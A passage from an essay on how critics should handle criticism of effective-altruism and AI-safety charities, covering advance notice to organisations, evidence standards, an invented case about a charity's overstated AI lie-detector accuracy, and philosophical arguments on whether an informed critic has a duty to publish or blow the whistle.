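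Fear of retaliation is a more serious problem for Kaufman's rule. One commenter objected that critics often have this fear and are afraid even to admit it. Kaufman then added an exemption for critics who expect retaliation, which the commenter thought helped a lot. But a critic asked to justify using the exemption still has to admit the fear. Another forum member saw a similar flaw in an exemption for critics who would otherwise not publish at all, because anyone who claims it looks lazy. Critics whom the rule has silenced can't argue against it without revealing that they had something to publish. Even a promise of confidentiality may not protect a critic. One commenter recalled an organisation that promised confidentiality and then forwarded the criticism to the person the critic wanted to keep it from, which the commenter attributed to an honest mistake by busy people.

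Waiting also means that some posts never get finished. Kaufman wrote his own post in one sitting, and admitted that he does not always finish a post if he knows he will have to hold it for a week. He still thought the rule was worth following. Reception differed sharply by site, and at one point his post had 171 points on the EA Forum and 19 on LessWrong.

In February 2025 Vetted Causes, a small group that reviewed animal charities, explained why it had not given advance notice to the first two charities it reviewed. It said that they might have altered the web pages it cited, that talking to their staff might have biased the reviewers, and that a charity could have fixed a mistake quickly and then dismissed the review as out of date. Neel Nanda, an AI-safety researcher, replied that the group could save the pages in a public archive first, and that readers would still see who had prompted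 a correction. Kaufman worried more that a charity would use the time to threaten a lawsuit, recruit friendly commenters or prepare a rebuttal that looked thorough but was wrong in ways that took great effort to expose. He still favoured giving notice.

Vetted Causes took the advice, and by April it was asking for help again. According to its second *Request for Guidance* (2025), it had promised the charity Sinergia Animal at least 24 hours to review its next article before publication. Sinergia replied that it would say how much time it needed after reading the draft. Vetted Causes did not realise that this meant Sinergia might ask for longer. On the morning of 9 April, it sent a draft without most of its citations and said it would publish the next day. Sinergia objected that afternoon.

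Kaufman went through each email. He thought 24 hours was far too short and pointed out that, without the citations, Sinergia would have trouble checking whether the article misquoted it. Vetted Causes postponed publication. Sinergia had itself offered Vetted Causes 24 hours with its reply to the first review, but with more time if Vetted Causes wanted it (*Sinergia Animal review by Vetted Causes / Animal Charity Evaluators*, 2025).

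Small charities have the most trouble with short deadlines. Aidan Alexander, who ran a two-person organisation, recalled that a critic's warning had gone to his spam folder while his only colleague was on leave. He learned of the critique when he read it on the forum. A critic can prevent this by asking the charity to confirm that it has received the draft.

### The poll and the moderators

In spring 2025 the EA Forum gave its users a tool for running polls (EA Forum, *Polls*, 2025). That May, Jason, a lawyer who often comments there, used it to ask how far members should expect critics to give an organisation notice, meaning enough time for a reply to appear alongside the post. Voters in *Poll* placed themselves on a scale from seeing notice as optional to wanting it almost always. Jason limited the question to criticism that could seriously damage a reputation if people read it without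 a reply. He excluded ordinary disagreements and responses to a recent news story or to something the organisation had recently published. Giving notice did not oblige the critic to negotiate or change anything.

Jason had guessed that the median voter would be about 70% of the way towards "almost always". Most of the voters who explained themselves favoured giving notice by default, with exceptions, while a couple opposed anything that made criticism harder. One thought whether to give notice should depend on how much money the organisation had, how much criticism it was already getting and how harsh the new criticism was. There were only a dozen comments, so they may not reflect the overall vote.

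A second question was how long the notice should be for an organisation with about seven staff. One voter wanted three weeks, because people take two-week holidays. Another chose two weeks and thought anything longer would be a heavy burden on the critic. Jason wanted a fairly clear minimum that would protect critics who met it, since otherwise people would argue about the notice instead of the criticism.

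Shortly before the poll, the forum's moderators had asked critics to contact an organisation in almost all cases and give it time to reply. They encouraged this practice but did not make it a rule, and they would not ban anyone for ignoring it. They also offered to contact the organisation on a critic's behalf, which could help someone too nervous to write.

That offer is less reassuring to a critic of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which pays for the moderation. Sarah's *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* tells moderators to lean against moderating criticism of the centre and, if possible, to let someone outside the centre handle such cases.

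If critics are free to choose whether to notify an organisation before publishing, any pressure to do so has to come from readers. Jason suggested that readers could vote down a post published without notice, or wait for the organisation's side before discussing it. Kaufman disliked using votes this way. He preferred that critics mention at the end of a post that they had sent the organisation a draft, and that organisations thank them for it, so that others would copy the habit. His approach is slower but safer, because critics with good private reasons for not giving notice do not lose readers.

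### Evidence and accusations

Notifying a charity of a criticism helps it only if the criticism is specific enough to answer. In one online debate about these norms, a participant proposed that anyone who calls an organisation unethical should have to give some explanation when asked. Another worried about people who could share only a few details because the rest were confidential. They agreed that a partial explanation was acceptable. For example, a critic could outline a bad experience and say that most of the details had to stay private.

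The second participant also thought people who praise an organisation should meet the same standard. This seems right, since an unsupported recommendation can misdirect money just as an unsupported attack can. In early 2025 Sinergia advertised that each dollar it received helped 354 piglets. If only critics had to show how they reached their conclusions, a figure like that would go unchallenged until a volunteer spent weeks checking it.

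Vetted Causes checked the figure and published a critique on 21 February. Sinergia admitted on 17 April that the figure was wrong, according to Vetted Causes, but went on using it. On 21 April Vetted Causes accused Sinergia of fraud, citing a lawyer's opinion. Sinergia changed the figure to 285 within a day.

Vetted Causes still objected to the new figure, which gave Sinergia credit for a promise by the meat company JBS to stop notching pigs' ears by 2023, when the company's actual target was 2027. Sinergia had acknowledged the mistake in its records. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends Sinergia, corrected the date but did not redo the calculation. It considered its estimates cautious already and thought the change would not affect its recommendation.

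The wrong date was an error that donors deserved to hear about, but fraud requires an intention to deceive. Vetted Causes inferred that intention because Sinergia kept raising money with a figure whose basis it knew to be wrong. One reader answered that 285 was only about a fifth lower than 354, while estimates of this kind could easily be three times too high, so a charity might reasonably wait a few months and publish its corrections together. Another reader called the accusation false and complained that Vetted Causes had never retracted it. Vetted Causes closed in late 2025. Several readers credited it with improving how animal charities report their work, but also said it had become hard to trust.

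The accusation may have helped get the old figure off the page, since two months of milder criticism had not. But Sinergia had just admitted the mistake and might have been about to change the figure anyway. The accusation also led people to argue about the charity's honesty instead of its arithmetic.

Critics can reduce this risk by stating how sure they are of each claim. In the 2010 debate, Yudkowsky challenged Jonah S. to say exactly what "the worst" was, offer odds on it and name a neutral judge. The challenge was combative, but it is a useful test for any vague suspicion. Karnofsky lowers his opinion of people who express great confidence and are wrong, but tries not to think less of those who are mistaken but open about their reasons. If more readers did the same, critics could more safely publish their doubts before they were certain.

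Critics should also check the original source. Jonah S. asked Yudkowsky to apologise for some remarks that Alexander Kruel had put in quotation marks, but these were Kruel's summaries of video interviews. Jonah S. had not been able to watch the interviews and had warned readers of this. When someone objected, Jonah S. withdrew the demand and apologised for spreading a misinterpretation. The retraction was only a few lines long and appeared in the same thread as the error, where people who had read the demand were likely to see it.

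Anonymous accusations need more care because readers can't judge the accuser. One forum member wanted people to stop trusting unverifiable accusations from new accounts. This would stop many false charges, but also true ones from employees who are afraid to use their names. A critic can help by separating what readers can check from what they must take on trust, and by saying whether a source saw an event or heard about it later. Three people who all heard the story from the same colleague count as one source. In return, charities and their supporters should not try to identify the accuser. The EA Forum forbids its users to reveal an anonymous person's real name.

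### What the charity owes in return

Donors can learn a lot from how a charity answers criticism. In the 2010 thread, Yudkowsky first wrote that he had difficulty taking Jonah S.'s post seriously and that someone else could respond. A monthly donor replied that this comment had done more than anything else to persuade them to stop giving. Yudkowsky later wrote more personally that such debates exhausted him and that people held him to an impossibly high standard. Another reader said this second comment had raised their confidence in the institute more than anything else in the debate. Neither comment contained any information about the institute's finances or plans, so both readers were judging it by its most prominent member's manner.

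A charity should answer its critics' central claims but can ignore the minor ones. Karnofsky generally answers specific claims that are crucial to an argument against Open Philanthropy's decisions, and often ignores the rest. He reads the summary of a long critique first, and doesn't feel obliged to read more than five pages just because they are about his organisation. A charity with two employees can fairly do less. One voter commented on the poll that a few sentences of criticism are often enough if they identify an important and provable mistake.

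When the critic is right, the charity should correct the mistake where donors will see it and credit the critic. In the comments on GiveWell's 2007 post, a charity's research director complained that GiveWell had missed its own deadline for awarding a grant, and Karnofsky agreed at once, writing, "We messed up."

Charities also owe critics some restraint. Kaufman thought they should not make a critic feel guilty for refusing changes, and should not normally press for more time. Threatening a critic's job or funding is much worse, and it scares off other potential critics. Another forum member suggested that charities should talk to critics earlier, before the critics have spent 30 hours polishing a draft. Staff would then spend time on people with foolish objections or no real intention of publishing, so a small charity might offer early conversations only to critics who send a clear question.

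### An invented critique

Suppose Larkfield, a charity with eight staff, develops software to detect when an AI system is lying. In its appeal, Larkfield claims that the detector is 94% accurate and that three AI companies use it. Priya, a machine-learning researcher, downloads the program and discovers that many of the test questions also appear in its training data, so it may have memorised the answers. On 500 new questions, it is right 355 times, or 71%. She can find only one company that mentions using it. A former employee tells her that the director knew about the repeated questions before the appeal began.

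In her first summary, Priya accuses Larkfield of lying to its donors. But she has only one source for this, who would be easy to identify because only four people were at the meeting, so she leaves the allegation out. In her new summary, she writes that the detector works much less well than Larkfield claims and advises donors to wait for a better test. She is 95% sure that the 94% figure is too high and 60% sure that fewer than three companies use the program. She includes her 500 questions so that anyone can repeat the test.

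Next she saves the appeal in two public archives and emails the complete draft, with its references, to the director and the head of research. She tells them she will publish in two weeks and correct errors of fact, but won't negotiate over her conclusions. She also asks when Larkfield learned about the repeated questions. Anyone who had found them might ask this, so the question does not expose her source. After four days without an answer she writes again, and the director finds her first email in a spam folder.

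Larkfield confirms the problem and reports that its new test gives 78%. It also shows Priya letters from two companies that use the detector but have not announced it. Her doubt about the three companies was mistaken, so she deletes it. The director asks for another month. Priya refuses because the appeal brings in about $10,000 a week, and donors will already have given about $20,000 based on a wrong number during her two weeks' notice. Larkfield then corrects its website and suggests that the critique is now out of date. Priya publishes anyway, since earlier donors still need to know, and notes that Larkfield made the correction after reading her draft.

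Larkfield replies the same morning. It admits that the 94% was wrong, thanks Priya and promises to write to everyone who gave during the appeal. It also argues that her questions were unusually difficult. Readers can compare the two sets of questions, but both results are far below 94%, so this disagreement does not affect her main claim. The director, who sits on a panel that will soon consider Priya's grant application, withdraws from that decision.

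Larkfield does not say when it learned about the repeated questions, and Priya adds a note that she asked and got no answer. The former employee's account stays private. If it is true, donors will know that the number was wrong but not that the director knew this when he asked them for money.

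## Whether an informed critic has a duty to publish

If Priya, the researcher in the invented case, had kept quiet about Larkfield's detector, donors would have gone on giving because of an incorrect figure. That would have been bad, but anyone who thinks she had a duty to publish has to explain why her silence would have been wrong. Philosophers have offered several explanations, mostly while writing about careless colleagues and dangerous products, and these have different implications for a paid evaluator, a community member and an employee.

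### Preventing great harm at modest cost

The simplest argument for a duty to publish is that people must prevent great harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. In the philosopher Peter Singer's famous example, a passer-by who could wade into a shallow pond and save a drowning child must do so, even if it ruins an expensive outfit. If advanced AI threatens everyone alive, a critic who could reduce the danger by writing a blog post seems to have a similar duty.

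But the passer-by can see that the child is drowning and that wading in will help, while a critic usually has to guess whether the charity is failing, whether donors will listen and whether they will then spend their money better. McFarland's *Occidental Engineering Case Study* sets out four conditions for a duty to step in, from a study of corporate responsibility by John Simon and two colleagues. Simon and his colleagues had in mind the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours supposedly watched without calling the police.

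1. Something fundamental, such as a person's life, is under threat.
2. The potential helper is close to the problem. This mainly means knowing about it, but people in some roles also have a responsibility to look for problems.
3. The helper can act without suffering harm or neglecting important duties to others.
4. Nobody else is going to help.

An evaluator such as GiveWell meets the second condition because of its role, and usually meets the third because its job is to publish its verdicts. Employees know the most, but they often have the best excuse for staying silent because they also have the most to lose.

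McFarland considers the third condition too cautious when the threat is grave enough. An engineer who might prevent a near-certain meltdown at a nuclear power plant ought to risk losing their job to do so. An AI company's employee could be in a similar position after discovering that the safety test for a dangerous model does not work and that the company is about to release the model anyway. Someone who thinks a charity's research is mediocre is not in that position, because even if the danger from AI is equally grave, this critic's silence probably makes very little difference to it.

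Philosophers call a duty *perfect* if it requires a particular act, such as keeping a promise, and *imperfect* if people have some choice about how and when to fulfil it, as they do when giving to charity. Rescuing a nearby child in danger is usually considered a perfect duty, and sending money to a starving child abroad an imperfect one. Jennifer Lackey's *The Duty to Object* (2018) discusses Violetta Igneski's explanation of the difference. Igneski thinks being nearby matters only because there is then more likely to be one specific act by which a particular person can end the danger.

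A critic's duty to prevent harm is often strongest when a private warning would be enough. If a friend is about to leave a secure job for a charity that the critic knows is running out of money, the critic should warn the friend, but does not need to publish anything to do so. The duty is often weaker towards donors whom the critic has never met. They may learn of the problem only if somebody publishes it, but it is rarely clear that one critic's post would change what they do.

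### Correcting a false belief

Lackey argues that people can have a duty to object even when no harm will result from silence. Suppose a social scientist believes data that a colleague knows to be inaccurate. Nothing practical depends on it, but she could fairly be angry to learn that the colleague had said nothing. Lackey concludes that people have some responsibility for what others believe, especially when correcting a mistake takes little effort. She defines an objection as an assertion that aims to correct the record, even if it persuades no one. So critics can't excuse their silence just by saying that donors would have ignored them.

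Lackey does not think people must object to every falsehood, since doing so would take too much time and be ineffective. A colleague who raises 35 objections starts to look like a complainer, but 35 colleagues who raise one each do not. Because others will take only so many objections from one person seriously, she treats the duty as imperfect. A critic who has carefully corrected one charity's claims this year may therefore be free to leave the next charity to somebody else.

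Sometimes the duty becomes perfect. Lackey imagines a cancer researcher who has tested a treatment for three years and found it ineffective and often harmful. At a conference, another scientist speaks hopefully of the same treatment. The researcher must say something to that scientist about the treatment, and cannot make up for silence by correcting a different mistake elsewhere. A professional role can also make the duty perfect. A university's president may have to correct a distorted account of an incident on campus, even if many other people know more about it.

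An evaluator has a role of this kind and must be careful about criticising selectively. In another of Lackey's examples, two witnesses know that two murder suspects are both innocent. If one witness clears the first suspect but says nothing about the second, the police may reasonably conclude that the second is guilty. An evaluator that criticises one weak charity and doesn't mention another may similarly make the other look sound. It can reduce this risk by listing the charities it has not examined and those it has examined but will not discuss.

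According to Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence reconsidered*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg thinks silence is not usually a way of communicating. But he thinks people who stay silent after hearing a claim should expect their audience to infer that they accept it. Suppose a critic says nothing at a fundraising meeting while the director gives donors a false figure. If Goldberg is right, the critic should expect the donors to think everyone at the table agreed with it.

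This argument is much weaker for someone who reads the same figure at home. The donors don't know this reader exists, so they can't infer anything from the reader's silence. Readers of a public forum are usually in the same position, because nobody else knows which of them have seen a post.

In *Silence and Objecting* (2018), Lackey rejects the view that silence normally indicates acceptance, arguing that this view describes an ideal world and overlooks people who are systematically marginalised. Tanesini adds in *Speech in non-ideal conditions* that presuming acceptance ignores differences in power and can itself help to silence people. A junior employee whose visa depends on a charity may say nothing at its fundraising meeting while strongly disagreeing. Donors who know this should not count the employee's silence as support. They have much more reason to rely on the silence of a board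 member who could safely have objected, so that board member has a stronger duty to speak.

### Taking part in the wrong

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks employees should blow the whistle mainly to avoid being accomplices. In his view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, an employee must go public if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows.

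Davis developed this theory because he saw three problems with the usual one, which justifies whistleblowing as a way to prevent harm. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, calls them the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. Whistleblowers often suffer greatly for speaking out, some expose wrongs that do no obvious harm, and many fail to prevent the harm they warn about. For example, the engineer Roger Boisjoly testified to a presidential commission about the *Challenger* space shuttle only after it had exploded.

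Kline thinks these problems rest on misunderstandings of the usual theory. He also argues that Davis cannot explain why governments encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though disclosure may ruin a company's reputation and put its employees out of work. This is a good objection if complicity is supposed to justify whistleblower laws, since those laws presumably exist to protect the public. But an employee can still have a personal reason not to take part in a wrong, whatever the purpose of the law.

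Complicity is clearest for an employee who writes a charity's appeal while knowing that its main figure is false, and much less clear for a colleague who maintains the charity's computers. If the charity has merely chosen a poor research programme, there may be no serious wrong to be complicit in, since honest people can work hard on a bad idea. Muehlhauser, who as an intern felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate to the Singularity Institute, could have avoided any complicity by not asking for money.

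Employees can also stop contributing by resigning without giving a reason, so they need to publish to avoid complicity only if their past work will go on misleading people. For example, if an employee wrote a false appeal that is still on the charity's website, resigning does not undo its effect.

Davis's theory covers only people who are still inside the organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this odd, because it excludes familiar whistleblowers such as Edward Snowden. Outsiders can contribute to a wrong too. An evaluator who has recommended a charity and then learns that its main claim is false must withdraw the recommendation, because donors still rely on it. A community member who urged ten friends to give owes them a correction, but can make it in an email.

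*Silence as complicity and action as silence* argues that bystanders who have an obligation to speak against harassment can be morally complicit in it by failing to meet that obligation. This may be true, but the argument assumes that the bystanders have such an obligation, so it can't show that a charity's critics have one.

### When whistleblowing is permitted and when it is required

Richard De George, a business ethicist, proposed a stricter test. He wrote mainly about engineers and other workers in large corporations who know that a product is unsafe. His rule of thumb has five conditions, according to Lee in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. Meeting the first three makes it permissible for such a worker to go public, and meeting all five makes it obligatory. The table applies the conditions to an employee of an AI-safety charity.

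| De George's condition | The employee thinks the research programme is hopeless | The employee knows that the charity's appeal contains a false figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The harm is serious and considerable | Uncertain, since the charity may only be wasting money | Likely, if much money or someone's safety depends on the figure |
| 2. The worker has told superiors | Usually possible | Possible, but may put the job at risk |
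| 3. The worker has exhausted internal channels, including the board | Possible, but the board probably chose the programme | Possible, and the board can check the figure |
| 4. Documents would convince a reasonable, impartial observer | Rarely, since experts disagree about the research | Often, if the test results survive |
| 5. There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm | Rarely, since critiques seldom end a programme | Often, since the charity can quickly correct a figure |

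An employee who thinks the research is hopeless therefore rarely has a duty to publish. Even after its long review of MIRI's research in 2016, Open Philanthropy thought it might have misjudged the work. An employee who can prove that the charity is deceiving its donors comes much closer to meeting all five conditions.

The conditions in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* are easier to meet. The whistleblower needs good reason to believe that disclosure will *probably* prevent the harm without unreasonable harm or sacrifice. She need not try every internal channel if doing so would endanger her or other people. This exception makes sense for small charities, whose boards may consist of the director's friends, and for emergencies, since an engineer who learns of a danger just before a launch can't work through every level of a company. Boisjoly told his managers about his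 doubts before the *Challenger* flight but went no further when they ignored him, because he thought the decision was theirs to make.

De George's requirement to complain internally first makes most sense if employees owe their employer some loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that business ethicists disagree about whether they do, since some regard a job as simply an exchange of labour for money. A community member who uses only public information owes the charity no such loyalty. That person may have good reasons to give advance notice, but may object without first getting the board's attention. An evaluator who has seen private documents is more like an employee, because the charity shared those documents on certain terms.

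The fourth and fifth conditions are also useful for outsiders. Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as a member of the organisation concerned, so most community members and evaluators do not qualify. But they too have less reason to publish if their evidence is weak or nobody is likely to act on it.

Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, distinguish two justifications for the practice. Some philosophers see it as an individual's last resort, while others see it as an ordinary duty that helps an organisation answer for its conduct and correct itself. A charity can act on the second view by giving its staff a safe way to report problems and expecting them to use it. Its employees would then have a fairly strong duty to object internally, even when they had no duty to publish.

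### What a duty may cost the critic

In *Whistle-blowing and morality*, Bouville (2007) doubts that morality can require the sacrifices that whistleblowers often make. He cites Rothschild and Miethe's interviews with whistleblowers, two-thirds of whom had lost their jobs or had to retire, and 84% of whom had suffered severe depression or anxiety. These figures may exaggerate the usual danger, because researchers are less likely to hear about an employee whose complaint caused no trouble. But an employee can't know how an employer will react.

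Bouville also asks readers to imagine selling their houses and all their belongings and giving the money to starving people. He argues that this would save more lives than any whistleblower has, yet nobody does it. He concludes that people who insist that others make great personal sacrifices to save lives are inventing a rule they do not follow themselves.

This argument works against a duty to give up almost everything, but not a duty to give up an evening. People also sometimes fail in duties they have, so their behaviour does not settle what they owe. Most people accept that they owe more help when helping requires less sacrifice.

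Bouville also objects that people can't consistently call whistleblowing a duty and whistleblowers heroes, since a hero does more than duty requires. But the same act may be a duty for one person and heroic for another. Lackey gives the example of a graduate student with no secure job who speaks out against sexual violence while tenured professors stay silent. A professor who did the same might only be doing their duty. Similarly, a well-funded evaluator may have a duty to publish an objection that a junior employee could justifiably withhold.

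Bouville complains that De George's test ignores possible harm to the employee. The version Lee quotes does not mention such harm, but TU Delft's includes the condition of reasonable cost, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, De George considers the effects on the whistleblower. A test for critics of charities should include these effects, because a post that would do an evaluator no harm might end an employee's career.

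A duty to publish must also leave critics time for other things. The 2025 census lists more than 100 AI-safety organisations. If a careful critique takes 180 hours, writing one about each would take about ten years of full-time work. Even a critic who never feared retaliation would have to choose which organisations to write about.

### Doubts and promises

Lackey usually imagines an objector who knows that a claim is false or unwarranted. Critics of AI-safety organisations often have only a strong suspicion. If they had to publish every objection they thought more likely to be true than false, some would have to make accusations with a 40% chance of being wrong.

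Critics can often solve this problem by making a narrower claim. Someone might be only 60% sure that a charity does no good but 95% sure that it has published no evidence of doing any. Lackey's duty covers unwarranted claims as well as false ones, so this person could have a duty to point out the missing evidence without having a duty to call the charity useless. Aird, in *Objecting and quiescing, Aptly*, notes that philosophers have mostly discussed when people ought to object, and said little about what makes an objection good. This gap is serious because publishing a vague or careless objection may leave donors no better informed.

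The critic needs much stronger evidence to accuse a particular person, whose reputation may never recover if the accusation is false. Being 60% confident that someone committed theft may be a good reason to ask the board to investigate, but nobody has a duty to publish that suspicion.

Employees who have promised confidentiality should in most cases put that promise first. Keeping a promise is a perfect duty, while objecting is usually an imperfect one that a critic can fulfil in another way. An employee might, for example, criticise the charity's published plans without revealing what happened at a private meeting.

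However, some promises deserve more respect than others. A promise to keep donors' addresses or a dangerous technical detail secret prevents harm to other people, while a promise to hide a false figure from the donors who rely on it mainly protects whoever is deceiving them. Promises made under threat, as those of OpenAI's departing employees were, also carry less moral weight. Even then, an employee should reveal only as much as donors need to know.

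### Other critics and private channels

Lackey thinks the duty to object shrinks if someone else has already made the point effectively, and grows if nobody has. This might seem to encourage people to wait for someone else to object, as in the volunteer's dilemma. She replies that people can hold a duty together. If two people agree to paint a house and one fails to turn up, the other has to do more, because they promised to paint the whole house together.

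The philosopher Liam Murphy, by contrast, thinks that nobody has to do more good just because other people fail to do their share. Lackey tests this idea by imagining two people who pass a pond where two children are drowning. One person saves a child and the other does nothing. According to Murphy's principle, the rescuer has done a fair share and may let the second child drown. Lackey finds this wildly implausible. It would be just as implausible for a critic who could easily have prevented a disaster to justify staying silent by saying that it was a colleague's turn to speak.

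Her examples still don't settle how much extra a critic must do. Unlike the painters, people who know about the same flaw have usually made no agreement with each other. And saving the second child requires very little more of the rescuer, whereas a critic might lose a job by publishing. The silence of others gives a critic more reason to speak, but there is still a limit to what a critic can be morally required to do.

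Lackey would give more of the responsibility to people with greater knowledge and credibility, and she thinks people in secure positions often have a stronger duty than vulnerable colleagues. She cites an experiment by Kevin Munger, who used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist abuse. The abuse fell significantly when the rebuke came from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. Karnofsky's standing also seems to have won him replies that earlier critics did not get, though a dispute about a charity is very different from racist abuse on Twitter. An evaluator or a tenured professor should therefore usually go first, and could offer to check and publish a junior researcher's findings.

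Many critics would say that objecting in private is enough. Boot's *Obligatory whistleblowing* treats disclosing government wrongdoing as one way to fulfil an obligation to remedy it. If critics of a charity have a similar obligation, they can meet it by objecting privately when that works. Suppose one funder supplies $4 million of a charity's $5 million budget, and a private memo has a 15% chance of persuading the funder to withdraw. On average the memo will move $600,000, which is more than the $500,000 moved by a public critique that shifts 10% of the budget. The public critique may also do more damage to the reputation of other charities.

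The memo does nothing for the donors who supply the remaining $1 million. If the critic's duty is to correct their false belief, somebody still has to tell them. A private complaint also does not end an employee's complicity if the charity ignores it and keeps using the employee's work to mislead people. De George required workers to complain internally first, but he did not think this was always enough.

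A funder that publishes its review can relieve other critics of the duty to publish. In 2016, Open Philanthropy published its strong reservations about MIRI's research, so a critic who shared them had little need to repeat them. If a funder quietly declines to renew a grant, a critic who knows the reason may still have something important to tell small donors.

### Whether astronomical stakes strengthen the duty

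The argument from existential risk seems to make the duty to publish enormously strong. By Bostrom's most cautious estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a critique that lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion would save a thousand people on average. Most people would give up a job to save a thousand lives, and many would consider it a duty.

But this argument proves too much. It would also require the critic to give up their health, break any promise or tell any lie whenever doing so lowered the risk by the same tiny amount. Everyone, not just critics, would have to spend their lives looking for similar ways to reduce the risk, because no ordinary duty could outweigh a thousand deaths.

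The same calculation can also be a reason not to publish. If a mistaken critique weakened a good charity and raised the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion, an average of a thousand lives would be lost. The critic would need to know which effect was more likely, and nobody can measure either. Multiplying both by 10<sup>16</sup> makes the possible gain and loss larger but does not help the critic decide whether to publish.

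The Singularity Institute's leaders agreed with Karnofsky that a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people was a bad reason to donate. It is an equally bad reason to blame someone for not publishing their objections. Otherwise people could use the same argument to demand both donations to a charity and public attacks on it.

The stakes matter when a critic has good evidence that publishing would reduce a serious danger. McFarland's engineer should accept a greater personal loss to prevent a meltdown than to prevent a power cut. Similarly, an employee who can prove that a company is hiding a catastrophic fault in an AI system should accept more risk than one who has found an error in a charity's accounts. In both cases, the greater duty depends on the size of the harm and a real chance of preventing it.

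### One decision in numbers

A simple calculation can show a critic what to investigate before publishing. In an example with invented numbers, a community member is 60% confident that a charity with a $5 million budget does no good. A critique would persuade donors to move 10% of the budget, or $500,000, to other safety work.

If the critic is right, the move gains $500,000 of value, because the money was achieving nothing before. If the critic is wrong, it loses $250,000, because the money goes to work that is only half as useful. Writing the critique takes 180 hours, which the critic values at $100 each, or $18,000 in total. The expected gain from publishing is:

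0.6 × $500,000 − 0.4 × $250,000 − $18,000 = $182,000

The critic can also work out how confident they need to be for publishing to break even. If p is the chance that they are right, then:

$500,000p − $250,000(1 − p) − $18,000 = 0, which gives p = 268,000 ÷ 750,000 ≈ 36%

With these numbers, a correct critique does twice as much good as a mistaken one does harm, so even a critic who is probably wrong may do more good than harm on average by publishing.

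The calculation so far leaves out harm to other charities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the critique will make donors distrust the whole field and cost it $20 million. The expected cost is $200,000, which turns the gain of $182,000 into a loss of $18,000. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected result of publishing |
|---|---|
| The original case | $182,000 gain |
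| The critic is only 40% confident | $32,000 gain |
| The critic is 80% confident | $332,000 gain |
| Donors move 1% of the budget instead of 10% | $2,000 gain |
| There is a 0.1% chance that the field loses $20 million | $162,000 gain |
| There is a 1% chance that the field loses $20 million | $18,000 loss |
| There is a 5% chance that the field loses $20 million | $818,000 loss |

The result in this case depends mainly on the chance that publishing damages the whole field. Publishing still produces a gain if the critic's confidence is anywhere from 40% to 80%, but the original gain becomes a loss if the chance of wider damage exceeds about 0.9%. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 1.5% chance. A critic can't infer from the scandal over *Three Cups of Tea* how often an ordinary critique will hurt other charities.

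Silence could damage the field too. If the charity's problems grew into a scandal, donors might discover that several people had known about them for years and stop trusting everyone involved. Suppose publishing now would lower the chance of a later $20 million loss by one percentage point. This would cancel the 1% risk that the critique itself creates, and the expected gain would again be $182,000. A critic who counts only the damage from speaking will therefore be too cautious. Publishing may be better than doing nothing without being the best choice, so the critic should also consider alternatives, such as a private memo to the main funder.

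Even a critic who was sure that publishing would bring a gain would not necessarily have a duty to publish. The calculation counts losses to the critic the same as losses to anyone else. Suppose the critic is an employee with a 30% chance of losing a year's pay of $100,000. This lowers the expected gain from $182,000 to $152,000, which still strongly favours publishing. But the employee would be taking a large personal risk for other people's benefit. If people always had a duty to do whatever had the best expected result, the employee would have to take that risk, and would also have to give away most of their salary whenever the money would do more good elsewhere.

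Staying silent can be wrong even when publishing would do more harm than good. An employee who has written a false fundraising appeal owes its readers a correction, even if the correction might embarrass other charities and hurt the field overall, because donors gave their money believing what the appeal said.
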